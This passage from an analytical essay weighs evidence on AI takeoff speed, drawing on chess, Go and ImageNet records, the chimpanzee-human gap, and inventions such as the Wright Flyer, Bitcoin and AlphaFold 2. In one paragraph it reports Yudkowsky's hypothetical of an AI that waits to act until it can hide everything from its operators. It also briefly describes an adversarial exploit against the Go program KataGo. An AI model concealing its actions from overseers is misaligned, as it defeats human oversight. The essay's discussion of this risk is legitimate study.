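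Korzekwa (2020) dated the start for StarCraft from private discussion with people who write programs for it. For the end he used the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished thirteenth in that year's championship standings, some way short of the world's best. How well AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

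The choice of upper level can change the length of the crossing by years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the source of the poker figure, ends the crossing in 2015 with Cepheus, a program that had essentially solved the game. But Polaris, a program the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a group of professionals by a statistically significant margin. If the crossing ends with Polaris, it took about ten years instead of 18.

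Even with these caveats, machines took more than a few years to cross the range of human skill at the board games. If the starting date for chess were wrong by a decade, the crossing would still have taken about forty years. The games are therefore a clear counterexample to the argument that machines should cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. ImageNet is the exception, apparently because the range of human performance on it was narrow.

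### Three years on ImageNet

In the ImageNet task, a program sees a photograph and makes five guesses at its category, out of a thousand that include many dog breeds. An answer is right if any of the five guesses matches the official label. No score existed for untrained people, so AI Impacts staff and some friends took the test for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The best available figure for trained people came from one expert annotator, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images with an error rate of 5.1%.

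On these figures, human error rates on ImageNet range from about 5% to 19%, a factor of less than four. The winning program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won. Another neural network reached 4.5% in 2015. In chess, a beginner trails the world champion by about 2,000 rating points, which gives expected odds of 100,000 to one. Machines therefore had a much narrower human range to cross on ImageNet than in chess, and they crossed it just as deep learning was becoming the dominant method in image recognition.

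*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1%, one annotator's error rate, but treats it as average human performance rather than the top of the human range. It counts programs as beginners from 2013, when they made about twice as many errors, and as superhuman from 2017, when they made half as many. By that reckoning, programs took four years to cross the human range and finished two years later than if 5.1% is the top.

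Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015 if one counts percentage points, as AI Impacts does. The error rate had fallen by almost 11 points in the three years to 2015, and fewer than five points remained. The slowdown is much milder in proportional terms. The error rate fell by about a third a year from 2012 to 2015, then by about a quarter a year, reaching half the human rate by 2017. But about 6% of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, so it isn't clear how much of the later gain came from better image recognition.

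### Did chess slow down or speed up after the champion lost?

Progress is best documented in chess, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has been playing programs against one another on standard hardware since the 1980s. Other popular charts look more independent of its ratings than they are. For example, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures up to 2019 from a Chess.com video that drew mainly on the SSDF.

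IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. The score implies a lead of about 58 Elo points, though six games are far too few for a reliable rating. Deep Blue was a one-off machine with purpose-built chips. Programs that people can run at home, which the SSDF tests for its rating list, passed human level later. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates this to 2005. AI Impacts use 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Kasparov's rating was 2,851. Ordinary computers therefore reached that level eight or nine years after Deep Blue.

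The top ratings of chess programs at a few dates show how fast the programs improved before and after they passed people. The 1957 rating is from Moravec and the others are from the SSDF.

| Period | Top rating at start | Top rating at end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 | 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,631 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2006–mid-2020 | 2,902 | 3,558 | 47 |
| Mid-2020–end of 2023 | 3,558 | 3,586 | 8 |

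The pace fell by about a fifth after programs passed the best human. Extending the 1984–2006 line would still have given a good forecast for mid-2020. The line predicts about 3,710 points, which is 150 too high, an error of less than three years of progress in a fourteen-year forecast. By the end of 2023 the forecast would have been much worse, with the line nearly six years ahead of the programs.

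There was nothing special about 1997 either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) treats the whole period from 1984 to 2018 as a single straight line and finds no jump of ten years or more. The only one it considers notable came in 2008, two years after the ratings crossed, and was worth four years of progress. (AI Impacts' broader study of discontinuities dates this jump to 2007 and makes it slightly larger.)

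Faster hardware caused part of the 2008 jump. The SSDF moved some programs from a single 1,200 MHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores and eight times the memory, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points. A much stronger version of Rybka appeared at the same time, and it also caused large jumps on two other rating lists, which hadn't changed their hardware. Without the 120 points, the pace from 2006 to 2020 drops from 47 points a year to 38. But there were plenty of hardware upgrades before 2006 too, as the leading program of 1984 ran at 4 MHz.

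*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives a fairer split between hardware and algorithms. It ran the strong program Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time, which has much the same effect as running it on a faster or slower computer. It attributes 30–50% of the progress in ratings to computing power and 50–70% to better algorithms. The games were very fast, and the author warns that the result may not hold for longer ones. If it does, a forecaster who extended the trend in chess ratings was extending two trends, one in hardware and one in algorithms, and about a third to a half of the rise would have stopped if computers had stopped getting faster.

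The slowdown after 2020 partly fits this. In Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, Stockfish was still running on the same model of processor as in 2020. The margins of error at the top of that list are 28 to 50 points, as large as the whole gain since 2020. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) had reported the first rating above 3,600, but the same program fell to 3,586 after more games. The strongest programs also draw many of their games with one another, which makes it hard for a better one to pull ahead in the ratings.

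The rating scale has also changed. The Chessprogramming wiki lists several occasions in the 1980s when the SSDF lowered its ratings, and another in 2000, when it subtracted 100 points because the ratings made the top programs look too strong compared with people. A correction of 100 points is almost two years of progress, so little can be concluded from the difference between 58 and 47 points a year.

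In a September 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky guessed, when Christiano asked, that the chess graph rose faster around Deep Blue, levelled off, and rose again when DeepMind's programs arrived. He said he didn't have strong opinions about it and couldn't remember anyone being surprised by the chess trend. The list shows neither jump, though it would have missed Deep Blue anyway. He and Christiano both thought Go was the more interesting case.

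### How far ahead of schedule was DeepMind at Go?

The first AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and a third beat Ke Jie. These versions had started by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and it was stronger than all of them. AlphaZero, which came a few weeks later, applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. (Christiano says "AlphaZero" in his calculation, but the paper he cites is the one on AlphaGo Zero.)

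Christiano first measured the progress in stones. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. According to Grace's 2013 report for MIRI, programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached the fourth or fifth amateur rank, or dan, by 2012. By Christiano's count, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui came four years later and was four or five stones stronger, which was about on trend. He thought it was within one or two stones of the best humans. AlphaGo Zero then gained about eight more stones, which put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power and concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead.

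Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked what the chess graph would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks are as close together in Elo as they are in stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and worried that somebody had looked back for a measure that made the jump seem predictable. He also found the figure of eight stones hard to believe, and said he wouldn't be shocked if a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him a nine-stone handicap. He called the rise from fifth amateur dan to the top professional rank "a HELL of a leap for 4 years", and somewhat doubted that the earlier programs had been that good.

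Christiano answered that he was only using "stone" as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, 230 by DeepMind's conversion, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. Then he did the calculation again in Elo:

1. Before DeepMind, programs gained about 200 points a year.
2. DeepMind's ratings put its best program about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. At the old pace, that is 3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress.
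3. It took 5 years, so DeepMind was 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least 2 of those years came from using more hardware during play, which leaves 9.
5. Ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top, because a program that trains against itself becomes especially good at beating its close relatives. Allowing for this, Christiano said 7 to 9 years.

Christiano later added that his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10 years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He didn't explain why this was above the range he had just given. But Yudkowsky's suspicion about the unit was worth raising, since the estimate doubled when Christiano switched to the measure Yudkowsky had asked for.

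The result depends heavily on the earlier pace, which is its least certain input. Before any deductions, DeepMind would have been about 9 years ahead if the earlier pace was 230 points (a full stone) a year, and about 16 years ahead if it was 150. Christiano's guess of 10 years is exactly the threshold at which AI Impacts would start to call a jump a moderate discontinuity.

DeepMind's two papers in *Nature* support the 3,200-point figure. The 2016 paper gives Crazy Stone, the strongest of the earlier programs it tested, a rating of 1,929. The 2017 paper rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which is 3,256 points higher. It also rates the versions in between, which shows when DeepMind got ahead.

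| Program | Rating | Gain over the row above | Years of progress at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (2015) | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol (2016) | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie (2017) | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

By the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind had made about nine years of progress in the four years since 2012, which put it about five years ahead of the old trend. It gained the other six years of its lead in the next year and a half. Progress had therefore sped up before any program beat a top professional. Christiano noticed this too, and said he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level. The method and the amount of money behind it both changed while programs were still playing like good amateurs. A forecaster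 who extended the Go trend in 2014 would have underestimated progress both below and above human level.

### Why Go jumped and chess didn't

Christiano thought Go programs improved suddenly because few people had been working on them before DeepMind put in far more engineering and computing power than any earlier project had. He thought such jumps were typical of small fields and became much rarer as a technology grew important and more people competed to improve it.

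AlphaZero's chess rating provides a rough test of this. If the jump in Go came mainly from the power of the new method, the method should have produced a similar jump in chess. AI Impacts read AlphaZero's 2017 chess rating as just below 3,500, from a small figure with unclear labels. The straight-line trend in SSDF ratings from 2006 to 2020 passes through about 3,440 at the end of 2017. If the two scales are at all comparable, much the same method that was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go was only about one year ahead in chess, where programmers had been competing for decades. This is good evidence for Christiano's explanation, though it comes from only one pair of games.

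It also makes spending the thing to check in other fields. Large companies now spend far more on AI in general than anyone spent on Go programs in 2012, so Christiano expects AI progress to look more like chess than Go. Yudkowsky replied that he thinks of AGI as an innovation, while Christiano thinks of it as a measure of performance across a whole industry. An industry's average can rise smoothly while one invention within it does something new. Christiano accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI behaved like AlphaZero.

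Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Hanson expected gradual, shared progress because he thought powerful AI would need many separate tools and much accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this because one team, using a fairly simple design and no human games, had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within three days of training. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that success at it is weak evidence about how many tools a general system would need.

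Hanson is right that a board game can't settle how complicated general intelligence is. But AlphaGo Zero weakened his position somewhat, because it didn't need the knowledge of Go that people had slowly accumulated, and he might have expected a program to need that kind of knowledge. AlphaZero's success at three games was a small step towards generality, but all three are board games with fixed rules in which both players see everything.

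### What games leave out

As Yudkowsky's strawberry example suggests, few tasks that matter for takeoff are as easy to simulate as a game of Go. Games also have exact rules, so a program can check with certainty whether it has won. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples, and all the ones it knows best, are board games, and that AI may pass human level differently in other areas.

Elo ratings have no ceiling, so the chess record can show how fast programs improve after they pass every human, which ImageNet scores can't do for long. But there is a limit to how well anyone can play a game. A Canadian team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no future program can beat one that never makes a mistake.

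These records also measure a different kind of gap from the one in the village idiot claim. A beginner and a champion differ mostly in practice, and one person can cover much of the distance between them in ten or fifteen years. Yudkowsky was talking about people who would still differ after the same education. AI Impacts notes that general intelligence might behave differently from games because training makes less difference to it. The slow crossings show that a range of skill can be wide, but leave open whether the range of general intelligence is wide too.

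Finally, a program can have a superhuman rating and still lose to people. In 2022 a group of researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods and normally plays far better than any professional. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo failed to recognise as a danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo's developers later trained it against such positions, but the researchers found new attacks that beat it most of the time.

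The attacking program played poorly by ordinary standards and lost to amateurs. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can describe that cycle, because each player has only one rating. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 reflects its results against the opponents DeepMind gave it, none of which was searching for this kind of weakness.

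## What does the gap between chimpanzees and humans show?

Chess and Go programs each mastered only one game or a few. The usual example of a change that improved nearly every skill at once is human evolution. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives and have brains much like ours, but only humans have vaccines and spacecraft. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano asked for historical examples of sudden progress. Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 with a short list that included humans and chimpanzees twice.

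His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards.
2. Natural selection adds useful genes slowly, so it can't have added very many since then.
3. Humans can nevertheless do an enormous range of things that chimpanzees can't do at all. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also work out nuclear physics.
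4. So in at least one region of the space of possible minds, a small change in design opens many domains at once.
5. AI developers may come across such a region too, and AI would then become useful much faster than its earlier progress suggested.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. But the second is also less secure than it sounds.

### How alike are the two species?

Geneticists who compared complete ape genomes in 2025 put the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, though some other estimates exceed 7 million. Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, and less than 0.2% of the history of life.

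The familiar 1.2% figure for the genetic difference comes from a 2005 comparison. It counts only the roughly 35 million single-letter differences in the stretches of DNA that line up. According to the 2025 comparison, about an eighth of the genome doesn't line up one to one, so the total difference is larger. Most of these differences probably have no effect, and nobody knows how many affect thinking. The claim that few genes matter is therefore an inference from how slowly selection works. Yudkowsky himself expected that selection had altered many of the genes that shape brain circuits during this period, and the more of them it altered, the harder it is to call the change in design small.

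A human brain is around 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's is around 400. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons in humans and roughly 6 or 7 billion in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky also said that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had grown twice as fast as the rest, which would suggest that more than size had changed. Anatomists disagree about this. Gabi and colleagues (2016) counted neurons and found that the prefrontal cortex had about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. Donahue and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex was up to a fifth larger in humans than in chimpanzees.

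Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, so a living chimpanzee is only a stand-in for the starting point of human evolution. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* describes a long disagreement over what that ancestor was like. Some researchers think it was close to a chimpanzee, while others think neither chimpanzees nor bonobos resemble it much. Few fossils of African apes survive from the period when it lived, so every reconstruction is speculative.

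### Is it mostly a matter of size?

Christiano thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in neuron count, along with changes similar to those already under way in other primates. He reasoned that because chimpanzees are extremely clever compared with most animals, whatever makes humans special was probably well advanced before the two lineages split. He had also extrapolated the relation between brain size and test scores in people down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, which gave a score about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, because people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones.

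His main objection was that if adding neurons were enough to produce human-level intelligence, another large animal should have evolved it long before us. Elephants have larger brains than we do, and a large dinosaur could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of its energy.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman compared the brains of humans and other animals. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, where they probably help to control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Primates also pack neurons unusually densely. Each tenfold increase in neurons takes about 40 times the brain mass in rodents but only 13 times in primates. Shulman read this as evidence of an improvement in the brain's "hardware". He also suggested that intelligence is less useful for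 survival in animals without hands. But he didn't find these explanations fully satisfying, and he noted that brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influence on people's cognitive ability.

The argument about elephants and dinosaurs concerns what primates had that other animals lacked. When Cotra pressed Yudkowsky on this, he agreed that his model didn't require a major innovation after the split with chimpanzees in the same way. He was much surer that our ancestors' brains already worked better than a dinosaur's. Cotra then asked why the equivalent breakthrough in AI should still lie in the future. If evolution made the crucial improvement long before humans and then scaled it up, the counterpart in AI might be neural networks in the 1960s, or the training method that spread in the 1980s.

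Her question weakens the argument for a future breakthrough, but it doesn't make a slow takeoff more likely. Suppose the gap comes from brain size, which differs by a factor of about three. Suppose also that brains and transformers scale alike, as assumed in the estimate of two and a half years from the median person to a once-in-history genius. Developers would then cross the gap in about 19 months. That would be fast, though people could predict it from the trend in computation.

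### Evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness

Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it. He argues that evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Developers do select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

Shah gave himself as an example. Suppose he studies physics for years, learning a lot of mathematics, and then takes up abstract algebra and masters it quickly. A graph of his ability at algebra would show a sudden leap, but only because he had been working on something else. If he had studied algebra from the start, his ability would have risen gradually.

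Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people optimise for generality. He thought it very plausible that AI would become general earlier than animals did, in systems that were otherwise weaker. But he thought Christiano had explained away the one known case and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he said, we now know that you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability". He argued that there are places in design space where this happens, and that AI research may run into one.

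Both points can be true, because there may be both a gradual path to general intelligence and a steep one. Which one developers follow depends on whether a little of the crucial ability is useful. If slightly better language or imitation already makes a system more useful, developers will improve it step by step. If the ability is nearly useless until several other skills are in place, selecting for usefulness won't help much, and AI could still improve abruptly when the last of those skills is added.

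Ngo had earlier given a 50% chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, in which case human progress could have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He gave only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. As a warning, he cited the years when AI researchers neglected neural networks after an influential book criticized them. Christiano's reply seems to depend on both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. One commenter therefore asked why Ngo hadn't moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo answered that each time he subdivided the question further, he became less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing. That is a sensible reason to distrust the 15%, but it also makes Christiano's reply look less decisive than it first appears.

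### Has AI already had the benefit of culture?

Ngo himself attributed the gap to culture. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but they don't build up knowledge over the generations, so there was little selection for brains that were good at using such knowledge. Humans acquired a set of fairly small adaptations for language, imitation and teaching, and their stock of knowledge began to grow. Being good at learning from others then became more useful, which helped the stock grow faster. AI systems, in contrast, train on human language and knowledge from the beginning, so Ngo concluded that culture won't be a source of large gains for later systems.

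Small improvements in copying can make a skill last much longer. Suppose people pass a skill from one learner to the next, and each copies it correctly with probability p. The first failure comes, on average, at copy number 1/(1 − p). That's the tenth copy if p is 90%, the twentieth if it's 95% and the hundredth if it's 99%. A species that gets slightly better at imitation could therefore go from losing most of its inventions to keeping them, without its members becoming much better at thinking.

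Experiments give this explanation some support. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees each solved roughly two thirds of the physical problems, which involved space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. But most of the chimpanzees were older than the children, who still had years of development ahead, so the result doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things. The testers were also human, which may have helped the children with the social tasks.

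Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation more directly by giving groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, after 30 hours with the box. In five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught, imitated and talked to one another, and gave away some of their rewards.

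However, the difference may be one of degree. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle with 66 chimpanzees for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. So chimpanzees can learn a skill from others that they fail to invent themselves.

Access to culture isn't enough either. In the 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee alongside their baby son for nine months, and she didn't learn to talk. Another couple later raised a chimpanzee called Viki, who learned to say about four words. Some apes have learned more than a hundred signs, but researchers dispute whether apes ever combine them into sentences. These chimpanzees lacked something that lets human children learn language in a human household. The evidence fits an explanation in which individual brains had to change somewhat before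 culture could produce the rest of the gap.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against inferring the cause of the gap from modern humans. People today are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from earlier generations, but that ability may have developed after the change it is meant to explain. Similarly, modern chihuahuas differ a lot from modern wolves, but this doesn't mean that their ancestors had an unused surplus of loyalty and harmlessness. Tests on living children and apes are open to the same objection, because they compare only the two ends of a process that lasted millions of years.

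Yudkowsky gave almost no public answer to Ngo's explanation. He said he had a detailed picture of what systems like GPT lacked, but that correctly listing the missing abilities would help people build dangerous AI. He may have had good reasons to withhold the list, but nobody else can give it much weight without seeing it. Ngo's explanation, by contrast, accounts for much of the gap with mechanisms that researchers can at least partly observe.

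### Could something similar happen again?

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further than Ngo. He says the difference in understanding and technological competence between chimpanzees and modern humans is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one that nobody can repeat. On this view, it's misleading to expect AI to be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

A population can gain language only once, and AI trained on our writing starts well past that point. But this doesn't rule out other steps of similar size. An observer who had never met a species with language would probably not have listed language among the things apes lacked.

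Shulman suggested two candidates in his comments on Ngo's write-up. One is a lower error rate per step. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, and raises the length of the longest task that can be completed at least half the time from 68 steps to 692. The same arithmetic could explain part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, since our ancestors may have needed to think and copy only somewhat more reliably to manage much longer chains of thought and copying.

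Ngo's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that no large gains remain. But the gain from reliability needn't be sudden. When errors are rare, the length of a manageable task grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, so it will jump only if the error rate drops suddenly.

Shulman's other candidate is a "super-culture" of a kind people can't have. A person spends years passing on a skill, and much of it gets lost. Engineers can copy a trained network exactly, as many times as they like, so whatever one copy has learned can go to all the others. Training on human writing gives a system what people have already worked out and written down, but AI systems might still gain more by adding to that knowledge themselves and copying what they learn to one another this quickly.

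### Would anyone have seen it coming?

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a forecaster would have predicted during human evolution. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists dispute several of them.

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 6,000,000 |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3,300,000 |
| Brains about twice a chimpanzee's size | 1,500,000 |
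| Brains close to their present size | 300,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 |
| Writing | 5,000 |
| First Moon landing | 57 |

Christiano saw a series of accelerations, each with some warning on its own timescale. He said that brains were growing unusually fast millions of years ago, that culture was speeding up hundreds of thousands of years ago, and that by 20,000 years ago it should have been clear that something extraordinary was only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have made that forecast. He imagined a sensible observer at the time objecting that humans could still eat only what their surroundings offered, and that their handaxes did not compare with livers and wasp stings.

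Christiano has the benefit of hindsight, and it's easy to find an accelerating trend in a table whose entries someone chose afterwards. But the dates count against the idea that a change in the brain led straight to a change in power. Human brains reached roughly their present size almost 300,000 years before farming and have grown little, if at all, since. Someone extending the trend in brain size would have missed nearly everything that followed. A better forecast would have needed some measure of accumulated knowledge or population, and the forecaster would have had to recognise beforehand that it mattered.

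### How much can one case support?

The gap is good evidence for the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, that minds can become vastly more capable without a complete redesign and that a system with 95% of the parts won't necessarily have 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. It's much weaker evidence for the fifth step. One case can't show how common regions of such rapid gains are, whether AI has already passed through one, or how many months or years the passage would take when developers, rather than natural selection, choose the changes. It's also a case of animals reaching human level, so it isn't direct evidence about the pace beyond that level.

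There is also a selection effect, because only a species that made the jump can ask how likely it was. Even if a technological species arose on just one planet in a million, its members would look back on a lineage that succeeded. Yudkowsky devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to this kind of bias in observing our ancestors.

A quick transition to technology would be some evidence that the last step wasn't extremely hard, even after allowing for the selection effect. Suppose the step was so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet has. On the rare planets where it happened in time, it would be about as likely to come late in the available period as early. If that period were a billion years, the chance of the step coming within the first six million would be only about 0.6%.

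But the split with chimpanzees is an arbitrary starting point. We count from it because chimpanzees happen to be alive, while *Homo erectus* and all the other species in between are extinct. If Neanderthals had survived, our closest relatives would be a species that separated from us about 600,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours and made similar tools for much of that time. People would then probably see a range of species between apes and humans, and fewer would call the difference a jump.

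## Do nuclear weapons, aircraft and other inventions show that progress jumps?

Inventions may be a better guide to AI than human evolution, which is a single case that nobody steered. There are thousands of inventions, and people made them on purpose. Christiano thinks the history of technology shows that valuable things usually improve gradually. Yudkowsky thinks important things sometimes appear suddenly. His examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb, Bitcoin and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

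### Why a worse version should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of an invention first. He says this happens when many people are trying to build the invention and the worse version is easier to make and almost as valuable. So he expects weaker AI to make the world economy grow by about 50% a year before stronger AI makes it grow by 100% a year, with years between the two.

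He makes a similar argument about money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half as much would probably have bought one that could transform the world, and its investors would have made enormous profits in the meantime. It would be strange if every investor had passed this up.

His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling 19% and a two-year doubling 41%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so he predicts that growth will pass through these intermediate rates on the way to 100%.

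It could pass through them quickly. A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. The table below holds human output constant at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
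| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost exactly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and would more than double with ordinary growth in human output. It then doubles again in one year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though an economist would have seen nothing unusual in year 1. AI Impacts compared the test with Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one, like this example, lasts months or years.

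Christiano gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff and a 10–20% chance to something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes.

### What does 95% of a technology get you?

Yudkowsky expects GDP to stay on trend until an AI ends the world, and said he would happily argue that GDP won't double within four years before then. He accepts that this AI will have precursors and that people will be able to call its development continuous in hindsight. But he thinks 95% of a technology can produce hardly any of its effect, as in the chimpanzee case. A design with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas can fail because it lacks the last one. He also pointed out that "before" can mean five days or five years.

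Effects can also depend on thresholds in the world around the AI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has a good reason to do nothing, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything can act, and the operators would see no sign of trouble until it did.

He said he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which 95% of a technology brought at least 10% of the impact. The steam engine seems to be one. Mine owners installed several hundred of Thomas Newcomen's engines to pump out water in the sixty or so years before James Watt sold a version that burned far less coal.

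The two men also measure closeness differently. Christiano's "slightly worse" describes results, while Yudkowsky's 95% describes the ideas that go into a design. They can both be right, since a project that lacks one idea may produce nothing, yet people may still build something half as good before the real thing. So for each of Yudkowsky's cases we need to know whether anything half as good existed first, and for how long.

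### The Wright Flyer

The Wright Flyer was new in combining an engine, a pilot and reliable control, but its distance and speed weren't far from those of earlier aircraft. In December 1903 it made four flights, the longest of them 852 feet. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour. The Wrights' 1902 glider had covered 622 feet in one glide, and in 1896 an unmanned steam-powered model by Samuel Langley had flown more than 3,000 feet at about 25 miles an hour. Yudkowsky said that the Wrights had built earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. This is true if one counts only powered aircraft with a person on board.

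The Wright Flyer took years to have large effects. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in 1914 and lasted only a few months. AI Impacts found just one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976. That was in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, was 19 years ahead of the trend. Christiano commented that people had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that flying became an industry while they did so. The case supports Yudkowsky's claim that an invention can arrive suddenly, but it is poor evidence that the effects can be sudden too, which his argument about AI requires.

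### Bitcoin

Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Cryptographers had published proposals with many of the same ideas since the 1990s, but none became a currency that people used. The earlier trend in cryptocurrency transactions is therefore flat at zero, and any later number above zero would be an infinite jump by AI Impacts' formula, as with the first scooter of a new brand.

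The jump disappears with a broader measure. E-gold, a company that held gold for its customers and let them pay one another online, was handling about $2 billion in payments a year by the mid-2000s. When Bitcoin started in 2009, hardly anyone used it to pay for anything, and the total value of all bitcoins didn't reach $1 billion until 2013. So the missing idea mattered as much as Yudkowsky said, but its effect took years to grow.

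### AlphaFold 2

Every two years, teams of biologists and programmers compete to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100, and a prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory result. The table shows median scores on the hardest class of proteins.

| Contest | Best team | Next best team |
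|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) | 52.5 |
| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) | About 62 |

The best scores had hardly improved in the ten years before 2016, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected a score of 87 to take many decades. But the best score rose by about 9.5 points a year between 2016 and 2018. At that pace, AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points would have taken three years, and it took two. The best score among DeepMind's rivals rose by about 22 points in four years, or 5.5 a year, so AlphaFold 2's lead of 25 points over them was equal to four or five years of their progress. All of these figures are rough, because the proteins change from one contest to the next.

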